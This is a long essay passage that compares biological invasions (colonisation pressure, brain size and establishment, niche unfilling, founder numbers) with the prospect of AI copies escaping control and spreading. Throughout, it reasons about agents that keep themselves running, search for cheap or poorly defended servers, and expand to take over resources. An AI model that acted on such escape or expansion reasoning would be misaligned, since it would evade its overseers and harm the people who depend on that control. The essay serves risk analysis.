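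### Many trials at a small chance

Even if the tens rule were right and each introduction had a 1% chance of producing an invasion, a long series of introductions would probably produce at least one. With 500 independent introductions, the chance of at least one invasion is about 99.3% (1 − 0.99^500), and the average number of invasions is five. The chance of at least one reaches about 50% after 69 introductions.

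Invasion biologists call the number of species that people introduce "colonisation pressure", and Pearson lists it among the influences on how many species establish. An AI company that runs many copies of its systems may resemble a busy port in having many trials, but whether any of them succeeds depends heavily on the chance per trial. If that chance is one in 10,000, 500 trials produce at least one success only about 5% of the time.

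It also depends on the trials being independent, and trials by copies of one AI model are not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a particular model has the skills to keep itself running without human help. If it does, each copy that tries has a 10% chance of success, and if it doesn't, every copy fails. Any single trial still has a 1% chance of success, but 500 copies now have only about a 10% chance of producing any success. If the model has the skills, about 50 copies succeed, so the average across both cases is still five.

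Capellini and colleagues conclude from studies of individual introductions that a species' success in one place strongly predicts its success in others. When a species that has succeeded elsewhere fails, the main reasons are unsuitable habitat and too little effort to introduce it. The researchers therefore treat a mammal as able to establish if it has done so even once. This is sensible for studying what a species can do, but a species released twenty times has more chances to qualify than a species released once.

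Running 500 copies of a model is therefore more like releasing one species 500 times than releasing 500 species. The copies have the same abilities and blind spots, so a single security fix could stop all of them. But people give them different tasks, tools and passwords, and some of the networks around them are better defended than others. A thousand attempts may amount to many trials if each targets a different network, but to little more than one if they all target the same well-defended network. The chance of success can also change over time, because defenders learn from the first break-in and companies release more capable models.

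The rate also depends on what counts as an introduction. If each new model is one introduction, there might be 100 in some period, and ten escapes would be a rate of one in ten. If each session in which an agent can reach the internet is one, there might be ten million, and the same ten escapes would be a rate of one in a million.

Most AI use would not count as an introduction by the standards biologists apply to plants and animals. A model that answers questions on its developer's servers is still confined, like a house plant. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spreads much more widely, but it is more like a crop because people still choose the computers and pay for the electricity. The closest equivalent to an introduction would be a copy running outside the control of whoever deployed it, with some way to get what it needs to keep running. The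 Hugging Face breach was at most a partial case, because the model itself never left OpenAI's servers.

Counting only such copies would give a more useful rate, but the records might be even worse than those for birds. Failed bird introductions tend to disappear from the records, while successful ones are hard to miss. With AI, a company may keep detailed logs of a failed escape private, and a copy that pays for a rented server may go unnoticed for a long time. We can't easily predict whether the published cases would overstate or understate how often escapes succeed.

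### Would a few expanders take over?

Even if most AI agents stopped at a modest amount of resources, like the agent in the earlier example that rented four servers, the few that kept going could end up with nearly everything. Carlsmith considers an extreme version of this in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition in the very long run. He imagines agents that want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible, and calls their values "locust-like".

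He challenges the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. An agent that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips could gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. But a locust-like agent might do something that neither would want to copy. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn the whole thing to get to the next one 1% faster. The other agents wanted to use the galaxy, so matching that speed would defeat the purpose of going there. They also can't negotiate an end to the waste, because the locust-like agent doesn't see it as waste.

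Carlsmith also suspects a more gradual pressure in the same direction. An agent that begins to value power for its own sake may have an edge over one that treats it as a means, so competition could favour such agents even if nobody set out to build them.

Carlsmith has several doubts about the argument. It depends on details of space travel and warfare, and he says he is no expert in either. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage at perhaps 80%. Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the values that cause the most trouble. He also doubts that agents can be ranked from least to most competitive, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

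If one AI system in a thousand increases its resources by 10% a month and the rest stay as they are, the expanders hold only about 1% of all resources after two years. After six years they hold about half, and their share keeps rising towards 100%.

This happens only if the growth never slows. If the expanders can run on just 5% of the available computers, they stop growing at 5%. If people find and shut down 12% of them each month, their numbers shrink by about 3% a month despite the growth, and they never become common. The other systems might also start to expand once their share began to fall.

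Biological invasions have tested many times whether capable agents expand into every available niche, because introductions keep bringing fast-growing species into places full of slower-growing ones. *Regional invasion history and land use shape the prevalence of non-native species* (Liu and Essl, 2024) describes most established non-native species as inconspicuous, with a sizable minority that cause considerable damage. Kudzu, zebra mussels and feral pigs are in that minority. They have overrun many of the places they reached, but none has overrun everywhere.

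But this is limited reassurance, because an expander can look harmless for a long time. Pearson attributes much of the lag before an invasion to repeated doubling, because a very small population is still very small after it doubles. In the example above, the expanders held only 1% of resources after two years, and a surveyor might well have called them inconspicuous.

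## Do cleverer animals invade more successfully?

Overall invasion rates combine animals as different as rats and pheasants, but the argument about AI concerns capable agents in particular. If capability drives expansion, more capable animals should do better when people release them somewhere new. On land, they do seem somewhat better at establishing themselves. We mostly don't know whether they also spread further, because nearly all the studies cover only establishment.

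No single intelligence test suits both rats and pheasants, so biologists have mostly used brain size as a measure. For birds, they have also counted reports of a species doing something new.

### Brain size

*Behavioural flexibility predicts invasion success in birds introduced to New Zealand* (Sol and Lefebvre, 2000) first found that, among birds people had released in New Zealand, species with relatively large brains and more reports of new feeding behaviour were more likely to establish themselves. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) found the same pattern worldwide, across 645 introductions of 195 species.

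A cow's brain is far heavier than a rat's, largely because a cow is a far bigger animal. To compare relative brain size, researchers therefore predict each species' brain weight from its body weight and measure how far the actual weight is above or below the prediction.

Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, tested this in mammals. They left out introductions from the previous 20 years because it was too early to know their outcomes. Of the remaining 446 attempts, 343 (77%) produced a lasting population. Absolute brain weight did not predict which attempts succeeded, but relative brain size did, even after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses.

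The estimated effect of relative brain size was 1.94 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.64. For a species with the average 77% chance of success, a brain twice as heavy as its body weight predicts would raise that chance to about 86% if the researchers used base-10 logarithms of brain weight, or about 93% if they used natural logarithms. The number of animals released had an estimated effect of 0.94, with a standard error of 0.24. The two estimates are in different units, so their sizes can't be compared directly. The evidence for an effect of the number released is stronger, though, because that estimate is about four standard errors from zero and the one for brain size is about three.

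*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) examined 561 introductions of 72 amphibian and reptile species. Species with larger relative brains did better in six of the seven regions compared, but the pattern is less consistent than it sounds. Two of the largest effects were in sub-Saharan Africa, where the data included only two failed introductions, and tropical Asia, where they included only one. Almost anything unusual about those few species would therefore have seemed to matter. The range of uncertainty included zero in both regions and in Oceania.

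In Australasia, however, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. They also can't tell whether large brains helped elsewhere by speeding up learning or by sharpening the senses and improving coordination.

The results for birds prompted Drake, an ecologist at the University of Georgia, to check whether fish followed the same rule. Drake found no correlation between relative brain size and establishment, according to the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports a similar result from a smaller dataset of 39 species.

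The pattern can also disappear within a group of clever animals. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) compared parrot species seen in the wild in the continental United States, and relative brain size did not predict which had become established breeders. The only significant factor was how long ago each species had first arrived, although the researchers call their model cursory and did not include the number of birds released. *How to behave when marooned* (2022), a review of animal behaviour on islands, lists a study of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands. Perhaps nearly all parrots and crows are clever enough, and their success depends on other things.

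### Inventiveness

Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, doubted that brain size was a good guide to behaviour and used a more direct measure. Their data came from more than 3,800 reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. The compilers found these reports by searching 204 ornithology journals for descriptions such as "unusual" or "not noted before".

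For each of 247 bird species, Wang and Liu calculated the share of introductions that had succeeded. More inventive species succeeded more often, and the success rate rose by about seven percentage points for each point on the innovation score. Inventing a technique seemed to matter more than trying a new food, perhaps because a new technique lets a bird get food that is hard to reach.

The number of birds released was a slightly stronger predictor than innovation, with a t-value (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) of 3.6 compared with 3.1. Such a small difference is weak evidence about which matters more, but the effect of the number released shows that inventiveness was far from the whole explanation. Brood size and the range of habitats a species uses had no significant effect.

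Journal reports are an uneven record of inventiveness. Of the 8,645 species that Wang and Liu considered, 7,397 had no recorded innovation, and a score of zero may mean only that nobody was watching. Invasion success could also raise a species' score, because a bird established in twenty countries encounters more unfamiliar food and more birdwatchers who might report how it feeds.

Among the 144 introduced species for which Wang and Liu had brain data, innovation and brain size were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.046). Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, had found that birds with relatively large brains innovate more. A modest correlation might be hard to detect in such sparse innovation counts, especially among introduced birds alone. But if the two measures are unrelated in these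 species, the studies of innovation can't confirm the studies of brain size, because they are about different abilities.

### Why the place can matter more

Starlings established in New Zealand, but European robins did not. Tim Blackburn uses this pair in *What makes a successful alien introduction?* to introduce the problem of explaining why some introductions succeed. The difference might be due to the species, the number of birds released, or where people released them, and these all vary together, so their effects are hard to separate.

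*Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide* (Redding, Pigot and colleagues, 2019) analysed 4,346 introductions of 708 bird species, with its best model fitted to 1,530 of those introductions. Establishment depended most on conditions at the receiving location, including how closely they matched those in the species' native range and whether other kinds of introduced species had already established there, and less on the species' traits and the number of founders.

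This can be consistent with Wang and Liu, who ranked founder number first and innovation second. Suppose an inventive bird has a 90% chance of establishing in a suitable place and a 30% chance in an unsuitable one, while an ordinary bird has chances of 80% and 20%. Inventiveness then raises the chance of establishing by 10 percentage points, and a suitable place raises it by 60. If people release each bird equally often in suitable and unsuitable places, the inventive bird succeeds 60% of the time and the ordinary bird 50%.

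Wang and Liu compared overall rates of this kind, one for each species. That method shows the 10-point difference from inventiveness, but averaging hides most of the effect of place. Redding and colleagues looked at individual introductions, where the 60-point difference is easy to see.

Comparing averages can even give the wrong answer about the birds. If people release the ordinary bird in suitable places nine times out of ten and the inventive bird only one time in ten, the ordinary bird succeeds 74% of the time and the inventive bird 36%. Wang and Liu tried to allow for this by including the difference between each species' native and new environments, and found that this difference affected success.

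The study of mammals could account less well for whether the habitat suited the animals. Sol and colleagues divided the world into six large regions and a group of volcanic islands, so Ireland and Japan counted as the same place. They often didn't know what habitat people had released the animals into, particularly when the introduction had failed. Their result therefore shows that a larger brain relative to body size helps on average, but not how much it helps compared with being released somewhere suitable.

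The value of a large brain may depend on the place, as the reversed result for Australasia suggests. Birds can also cope with highly variable conditions in more than one way. Large-brained birds are unusually common in cold, seasonal habitats, according to *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, but grouse live there all year without especially large brains.

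### Other ways to succeed

Having many young may help a species establish even if it isn't clever, because a population that grows quickly spends less time at the small sizes where bad luck can wipe it out. The evidence for mammals is divided. Sol and colleagues found no effect of the number of young per year on establishment. The study by Capellini and colleagues described earlier, which used more species and a fuller family tree, found that each additional offspring per litter raised the relative probability of establishing by 3.8%.

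Capellini and colleagues also looked at spread, which the brain studies had not done. Of 74 established mammals whose later history was clear, 47 had expanded their range dramatically. These tended to have larger litters, and people had introduced them to more places. The researchers did not test brain size, so their study does not show whether clever mammals spread further. A large brain might even slow a species' spread, because large-brained animals tend to mature later and have fewer young at a time.

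Fecundity, like brain size, does not predict invasion success in every group. Among the fish Drake studied, species that produced more eggs did worse, while those that guarded their eggs or gave birth to live young did better. According to Practical Fishkeeping, Drake's explanation is that parental investment may matter more than fecundity.

The guppy is a small fish that people have carried around the world. In *How Reproductive Ecology Contributes to the Spread of a Globally Invasive Fish*, Deacon, Ramnarine and Magurran (2011) tested whether guppies could establish from very few founders. They put single pregnant females into experimental tanks and report a success rate of 86%. This doesn't take unusual intelligence, since the female is already pregnant when she arrives. Thousands of plants are also invasive, and they have no brains.

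Laboratory comparisons between invasive and native species have also produced mixed results. Szabo, Damas-Moreira and Whiting (2020) reviewed the few that exist in *Can Cognitive Ability Give Invasive Species the Means to Succeed?* Invasive green crabs learned to find a buried mussel faster than native blue crabs did, though both remembered the spot equally well ten days later. Common mynas, which are invasive in Australia, were better than native noisy miners at getting food out of containers. But when researchers gave a similar task to seven bird species in the wild, native Australian ravens did best, just ahead of mynas and European starlings, the two notorious invaders in the group.

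Two other comparisons give clearer evidence that animals can invade successfully without being better learners. The delicate skink and the common garden skink are closely related Australian lizards that both stow away in cargo, but only the delicate skink has established populations abroad. In a maze with hidden food, neither species showed any sign of learning the route. Delicate skinks do explore and hide more, which may be enough for a stowaway to succeed. Similarly, fruit flies from an introduced population in Chile were no better than European flies at learning where to lay their eggs, but they laid more eggs.

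Another problem is that most of these experiments test animals that have already invaded. *Biological invasions as a selective filter driving behavioral divergence* (2023) found that skinks in Hawaii, New Zealand and Lord Howe Island varied their behaviour more than skinks from their native Australia. Perhaps only the flexible lizards survived the journey and the first few years, or perhaps life in a new place made them more flexible. Either would produce clever invaders even if the species had started out no cleverer than its relatives. Szabo and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet directly linked cognition to survival or breeding and then to invasion success.

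Cognition seems to help species establish themselves even after accounting for other traits. In the mammal study, relative brain size still predicted establishment in a model that included fecundity, habitat diversity, native range and mating system. In birds, innovation remained a predictor after similar checks. Sol and colleagues suggest that flexible animals find food and avoid unfamiliar predators more easily, and that their lower death rates then protect a small population from dying out by chance. But having many founders or attentive parents can give a species the same protection.

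### How far this carries over to AI

Brain size is a poor stand-in for the capability of an AI system, and it isn't even a reliable guide across distantly related animals. According to *Bird brains*, parrot and songbird brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar size. *NSF Workshop Report* (2025), on measuring intelligent behaviour in animals, calls brain size a gross measure that may fail across distantly related species. The nearest equivalent for an AI model might be its number of parameters, but that resembles absolute brain weight, which did not predict success in mammals, and a model has no body weight to correct for.

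Innovation is a closer match because it is measured by what an animal does when it meets something unfamiliar. Developers could count how often a model solves a kind of problem it has not seen before. But an AI agent would have to carry out a long plan to keep itself running. A bird that works out how to open a container is not doing that, and none of the animal studies measured such planning.

The range of ability is a bigger difficulty. Wang and Liu's line starts at a success rate of 57% for a bird with an innovation score of zero and rises by seven percentage points for each point of score, so it passes 100% at a score of just over six. The line describes the birds they studied reasonably well, but it can't describe a bird ten times as inventive. A trend among animals gives equally little information about a system that can plan better than any of them. Our own species, the one animal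 with abilities far outside the range, settled nearly every kind of land habitat.

The parrot and crow results, by contrast, suggest that differences in capability may predict very little about which AI models persist if the models are close to each other in ability, or if all of them are well above the level the task requires. Security, cost and the number of attempts would then matter more, as time since arrival did for parrots. But if the task is just beyond what current models can do, a small improvement could matter a great deal. We can't tell from the animal studies which of these situations AI systems are in.

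Greater capability also takes more resources to sustain, since a large brain uses a lot of energy and a large model uses a lot of expensive hardware. A small model that earns $20 a day and costs $15 to run can support itself, while a better one that earns $60 and costs $80 cannot. So the most capable AI systems would not necessarily be the most likely to persist on their own, just as the smaller-brained frogs and lizards did better in Australasia.

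However, capability might give an AI system some control over the factor that mattered most for birds. People choose where to release a starling, and the starling can't check the climate first. An AI agent could search thousands of servers for ones that are cheap or badly defended, and try again elsewhere if it failed. In the example above, the inventive bird succeeded 60% of the time when people released it equally often in suitable and unsuitable places. If it could always pick a suitable place, it would succeed 90% of the time.

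## Do invaders occupy all the places where they could live?

An invader would match the strong claim about capable agents only if it established itself, spread, and ended up nearly everywhere it could live. Introduced plants generally spread into most of the types of climate that suit them, but they are absent from much of the land with those climates.

### Comparing climates at home and abroad

Biologists rarely know every place where a plant could live, so they usually start from the climates where it already grows. In *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history*, Rönnfeldt, Holle and colleagues (2026) combined 19 climate variables into two scores for each site, so that each site could be plotted as a point on a chart. They then compared the area of the chart covered by sites in a plant's native range with the area covered by sites in a new region.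 They left out climates that exist in only one of the regions, because a plant can't grow in a climate that its region doesn't have.

Suppose a plant grows in 100 kinds of climate at home, and 80 of them also exist on the continent where people introduce it. On the new continent, it grows in 60 of those 80 and in five others where it doesn't grow at home.

| Where the plant grows | Number of climates | Name of the outcome |
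|---|---|---|
| Both at home and abroad | 60 | Stability |
| Only at home, though the climate exists abroad | 20 | Unfilling |
| Only abroad, though the climate exists at home | 5 | Expansion |

Stability accounts for 71% of these 85 climates, unfilling for 24% and expansion for 6%. Some researchers instead measure unfilling as a share of the climates used at home (20 of 80, or 25%) and expansion as a share of the climates used abroad (5 of 65, or 8%), so figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

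In *Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (2012), Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues examined 50 plants that had invaded North America from Eurasia, or Eurasia from North America. Only seven (14%) had more than 10% expansion, which means growing in climates they don't occupy in their native range. More plants, 24 (48%), had more than 10% unfilling, which means being absent from climates they do occupy in their native range. Spotted knapweed was the only plant with more than 50% expansion.

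Rönnfeldt and colleagues found much the same in 1,566 introductions of 316 plants across eight regions. Median stability was 78.4%, median unfilling 17.6% and median expansion only 0.78%. A few invaders leave very little unfilled, such as invasive prickly pears, which had more than 89% stability according to *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*.

### Disagreement about niche shifts

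Other researchers think plants shift their climatic niches much more often. *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (2017) reports shifts in 65–100% of 815 species on five continents, depending on how the researchers measured a shift. *Most invasive species largely conserve their climatic niche* (Liu, Wolter and colleagues, 2020) combined 86 studies of 434 invasive species. Most of the studies had rejected the idea that species keep the same climatic niche when they move, but the combined results supported it.

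Much of this disagreement may come from the thresholds researchers use to decide whether a niche has shifted. Riera, Vilà and colleagues (2025), in *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants*, studied 158 plants in mainland Spain. To compare their results with earlier work, they counted a plant as having shifted if it had more than 10% unfilling, more than 10% expansion, or more than 10% of its niche in climates that don't exist in its native range. They call this threshold partly arbitrary. About 61% of the plants showed some shift, mostly a small one, even though stability averaged 75%.

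Riera and colleagues also used a more lenient test from Liu and colleagues, which counts a species as having kept its niche if stability makes up more than half of it. A plant with 55% stability and 45% unfilling would pass that test despite leaving nearly half of its niche empty, but it would count as having shifted under the 10% rule. For the claim about expansion, the amount of unfilling matters more than either label.

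Island animals behave very differently from most of these plants. *Patterns and drivers of climatic niche dynamics during biological invasions*, which covers amphibians, reptiles and birds native only to islands, reports more than 50% expansion in 54% of the cases it analysed. An island species may never have had access to other climates, so its home climates are a poor guide to what it can tolerate. Rönnfeldt and colleagues similarly found more expansion among plants with small native ranges. But the island animals moved into new climates without first filling the familiar ones, leaving about half of their home climates unfilled on average.

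Expanding into new climates doesn't seem to make a species invasive, either. Among 82 introduced ant species, the invasive ones had shifted their climatic niches less than the others (Bates, Ollier and Bertelsmeier, 2020, *Smaller climatic niche shifts in invasive than non-invasive alien ant species*).

### How much of the land do they fill?

A plant can grow in every type of climate that suits it without occupying much land. If it grows on one cold mountain but is missing from nine others like it, a chart of the climates it occupies may show no gap. Ecologists measure this geographic gap by mapping all the places with a suitable climate and calculating the share the plant has reached, which they call range infilling.

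Bradley, Early and Sorte (2015), in *Space to invade?*, compared the actual and potential ranges of 755 invasive and 9,402 native plant species in the continental United States. They expected the invasive plants to have smaller potential ranges, because a recent arrival has had less time to show which climates it can tolerate. The invasive plants' potential ranges turned out to be larger, but the plants had filled less of them. Native species occupied about 50% more of their potential range, on average, than non-native ones, according to *Researchers use new methods to survey native vs. non-native plants* (2015), a news release about the study.

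An invasive plant can therefore be more widespread than a native one and still have more room to spread. For example, an invasive plant that occupies 400 of the 1,000 grid squares where it could live fills 40% of its potential range, while a native plant that occupies 240 of its 400 potential squares fills 60%.

The release doesn't give the two averages. But native plants can't fill more than 100% of their potential range, so the comparison implies that non-native plants fill no more than about two-thirds of theirs on average. The figure is probably lower, because Bradley and colleagues think many native plants face strong limits other than climate. Some of the apparently empty land may be unsuitable for other reasons, such as its soil, and some may not be empty, because botanists haven't collected plants everywhere.

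### Widespread but not abundant

Range maps can also make an invader look more dominant than it is. Petitpierre and colleagues used map squares about 50 kilometres wide, so a single roadside patch could make 2,500 square kilometres count as occupied. If a weed grows in 40% of squares and covers 2% of the ground in each of them, it covers less than 1% of the land.

In *Abundance of introduced species at home predicts abundance away in herbaceous communities*, Firn, Moore and colleagues (2011) tested whether plants become much more abundant once people move them. Across 26 species at 39 sites in eight countries, plants were on average about as abundant in their new ranges as in their native ones, and large increases were unusual. A species' abundance at home also helped predict its abundance away.

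An average can hide a few very large increases, though, and a plant that is equally abundant in its native and introduced ranges may be very common in both. Across 64 grassland sites worldwide, non-native species were about six times as likely as native ones to dominate (make up more than 80% of the plant cover). So people do seem to be moving some very successful plants, but the results from Firn and colleagues suggest that most of these plants were already successful in their native ranges.

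### Delays and collapses

Some introduced plants stay scarce for years before they spread. This delay lasted 40 years on average and as long as 320 years. Delays of more than a century were more common among perennial plants. For 98% of the species with a delay, the climates where people recorded them during it differed from those where they later spread. The plants may have begun to spread once they reached a climate that suited them better, but patchy records could produce the same pattern.

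A species can also disappear from places it has spread to. Records collected over many decades may hide this, because a plant collected and pressed in 1920 shows only that the species grew at that site in 1920. If the population has since collapsed and nobody has gone back to look, the map still shows the site as occupied. Range infilling can therefore look higher than it is, for both native and introduced plants.

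### Two sparrows in North America

On 25 April 1870, a group of bird lovers in St. Louis released Eurasian tree sparrows from Germany. Audubon's *Eurasian Tree Sparrow* puts the number at about 20, while All About Birds' *Eurasian Tree Sparrow* puts it at 12. The group also released finches and linnets, but only the tree sparrows formed a breeding population, according to Lafayette Square Archives' *1870*. Within a few years they had occupied much of the metropolitan area.

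After house sparrows reached St. Louis in 1878, tree sparrows disappeared from urban areas but survived on farms and in parks and wooded suburbs. The tree sparrows had still not spread more than about 150 miles (240 kilometres) from the city after 130 years in North America, according to the Missouri Department of Conservation's *The Eurasian Tree Sparrow*.

The house sparrow's first successful release in North America was in New York in 1851, according to *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology*. By 1893 the species had crossed the continent, and it now lives from southern Canada to Guatemala.

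Climate can't easily explain the difference. Tree sparrows breed across much of temperate Eurasia and in Southeast Asia, so the climate in much of North America should suit them, but for more than a century they were absent from nearly all of that area.

But people helped the house sparrow far more, introducing it or moving it around North America at least 135 times, whereas the tree sparrow population came from the one release in St. Louis. At the average US speed of 17 kilometres a year given earlier, house sparrows spreading from New York would have covered only about 700 kilometres by 1893, less than a fifth of the way to the Pacific. Further releases and birds that travelled with people probably account for most of their rapid crossing.

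Competition from house sparrows may also have held the tree sparrow back, as Audubon suggests. But in parts of southeast Iowa, tree sparrows now outnumber house sparrows, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper.

The tree sparrow is also spreading now. *Range expansion by Passer montanus in North America* (Burnett, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) tracks its range from 1951 to 2014 using the Christmas Bird Count, an annual survey. The species had spread only about 125 kilometres north in its first hundred years, but over the study period the centre of its range moved north by 3.3 kilometres a year. An ecologist looking at a map in 1970 could reasonably have concluded that the bird had reached its limit. Even at that rate, a population would need about 350 years to get from St. Louis to the Canadian border.

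### A lasting limit or too little time?

Plants that arrived earlier should have less unfilled range if time is the main obstacle. Petitpierre and colleagues found no significant effect of time since arrival. Rönnfeldt and colleagues tested this for 770 introductions and found that unfilling consistently fell the longer a plant had been in a region. Riera and colleagues also found that plants with a longer history in Spain had kept more of their home niche. Rönnfeldt and colleagues' larger study had a better chance of detecting a modest effect, so time probably matters.

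Time since arrival is far from the whole explanation for unfilling. Even with a plant's traits and native range included, the models that Rönnfeldt and colleagues fitted explained only 7% to 52% of the variation, depending on the region. Unfilling was especially high on the Pacific Islands, probably because seeds have to cross the ocean between island groups. A plant could stay on one island group for centuries and then fill its range quickly once somebody carried it across. Petitpierre and colleagues similarly suspect that European plants have filled more of their niches abroad because European settlers took so many of them along.

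Native plants give some idea of how far invaders might spread with much more time. Stan Harpole, who co-wrote the study by Firn and colleagues, told Iowa State University that retreating glaciers left bare ground in the American Midwest about 10,000 years ago, so every plant now native to that ground had to spread there. If many native plants still face limits other than climate, as Bradley and colleagues suggest, invaders will probably never fill all the land that looks suitable for them.

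Repeated surveys can help show whether an invader has reached a limit or is still spreading. Suppose a plant leaves 40% of its potential range empty after 50 years. If the empty share falls to 20% after 100 years and 10% after 150, the plant mostly needed time. If it falls to 32% and then stays there, something else is probably holding the plant back. However, a range that has barely changed for a century can start to grow again, as the tree sparrow's did.

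The claim that capable agents expand into every available niche therefore needs a time limit, because otherwise any gap in an invader's range could be a place it hasn't reached yet. If the limit is a century, the tree sparrow is a clear counterexample. The house sparrow would come much closer to fitting the claim, but only with a lot of help.

### What unfilled range would look like for AI

For an AI system that spread by itself, unfilled range would be the computers it could access and keep running on, but where no copy was running. Suppose 200,000 servers have the chips a model needs, and 50,000 of them are cheap enough or poorly enough defended for it to use. If copies run on 2,000 of those, the model fills 4% of its niche. Those 2,000 servers might all be in one data centre or on 2,000 separate networks, so researchers would need to measure range and abundance separately here too.

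There is no such survey, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face. It found that 851,000 of 1.88 million public models accounted for 97.6% of downloads. The other million or so, each with fewer than 200 downloads, made up the rest. A sample of 2,875 of the most popular models, about 0.15% of the total, accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

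Hugging Face's own figures for 2026 look even more uneven. About 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). Downloads may not have become more concentrated, though, because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day.

Better models don't always get more use. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 models and compared each one only with versions of the same original model, which cost the same to run. In one family, a rarely downloaded version solved 96.0% of a set of maths problems, compared with 83.2% for the popular version. More than 90% of the overlooked models lacked documentation of what they were good at, so users had little way of finding them.

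*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that popular models tended to have longer descriptions and more code examples. But developers may write more about models they already expect to be popular, so better documentation might not raise downloads as much as the comparison suggests.

People do all this spreading of models, much as they shipped house sparrows around North America. Some developers specialise in repackaging other people's models, often compressing them to run on cheaper hardware. Three such groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in the data from Longpre and colleagues. These developers carry a model to new places and also expand its niche by increasing the number of places where it can run.

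Hardware still limits where the largest models can run. The average model downloaded in 2025 had about 20 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, because a few very large models pulled up the average. Most downloads were of models small enough for ordinary computers.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of where models are running. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that a company may download a model once and then use it on a huge scale, while automated tests may download another model repeatedly without doing anything useful with it. The report still finds that downloads follow the same broad trends as other available data on use. Public applications are concentrated too. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) finds that only a small minority of models on Hugging Face are linked to a public application there.

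We therefore can't use the download figures to estimate how much of its niche a self-spreading model would fill. A model with ten downloads may be a duplicate, a student's homework, or a good model that nobody noticed, but it hasn't attempted to spread itself. The figures do show that a model can be absent from many suitable computers even when copying it is legal and nearly free.

An AI model may also have much less time to spread than a sparrow. Longpre and colleagues note that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year, which gives people a reason to switch. A model that copied itself wouldn't need anyone to prefer it, but it would have to find its own computers, which users and repackagers now do for it.

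## Why do small founding populations often die out?

Some gaps in an invader's range are places that a few individuals reached before their population died out. Poor habitat can't explain all of these failures, because a small population can fail where a larger one would have done well. People who release animals for conservation choose the site carefully, as they do in biological control, yet at most about 30% of conservation releases establish, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*.

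### Chance deaths, bad years and inbreeding

Small populations can die out through bad luck alone. Suppose animals need no mates, and each one either dies before breeding or leaves exactly two young. If 47.4% die before breeding, the animals leave 1.05 young each on average, so a large population grows by about 5% per generation. But a line that starts with one animal dies out nine times in ten. Call the chance that it dies out q. The line ends if the founder dies before breeding. If the founder does breed, the lines of both young must die out, which has probability q². So q = 0.474 + 0.526q², and the solution below 1 is q ≈ 0.9.

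Bad years affect every animal at once. Suppose a good year doubles a population, a bad year cuts it to 40%, and the two are equally common. A good year followed by a bad one leaves 80% of the starting number, so the population shrinks in the long run even though the average multiplier is 1.2. *Pushed beyond the brink* therefore uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the yearly figures instead of adding them. Even where good years are more common, an early run of bad ones can wipe out a small population. Three in a row would reduce 1,000 animals to 64, and ten animals to fewer than one.

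Small populations also inbreed more, which can expose harmful genes, and they can lose useful genetic variation by chance.

### One founder, ten or fifty

As with repeated introductions, if each founder's line fails independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of n lines survives is 1 − qⁿ. When q = 0.9, that chance is 10% with one founder, 65% with ten, and 99.5% with fifty.

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of propagule pressure and establishment. On average, populations with more founders were more likely to establish in every subset of the data they analysed. To estimate how quickly the chance of success rises, they used 11 experimental studies in which researchers started populations of different sizes and checked which survived. Success was unlikely with about ten founders and very likely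 with about 100. Ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of success by about 11, so if ten founders had a 20% chance, 100 would have about a 74% chance.

If q is 0.97 instead of 0.9, the simple rule gives a similar range, with ten founders succeeding 26% of the time and 100 succeeding 95%. But the rule also predicts that very large releases almost always succeed, and the success rate of real releases never gets that high. The experiments may even overstate success, because some populations still alive when the researchers checked could have died out later.

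The rule assumes that the lines fail independently, but a bad year can hit all of them at once. Spreading the founders over several releases can help. If a storm has an even chance of wiping out any one release, a single release of 100 birds escapes half the time. With five releases of 20 birds in different years, at least one escapes 97% of the time, although each smaller group is more vulnerable to the other hazards of being small. Cassey and colleagues found no clear difference between the effects of more individuals and more releases, but only 14 of the relationships they analysed concerned the number of releases.

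### Can two birds be enough?

Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, dispute how much the number of founders matters. They analysed 832 records of bird releases and found that releases of two to ten birds succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 34% for releases of 11 to 100. They also argue that the records can make large releases look more effective than they were. People often added game birds to populations that were already established, so the total released may be far more than the species needed.

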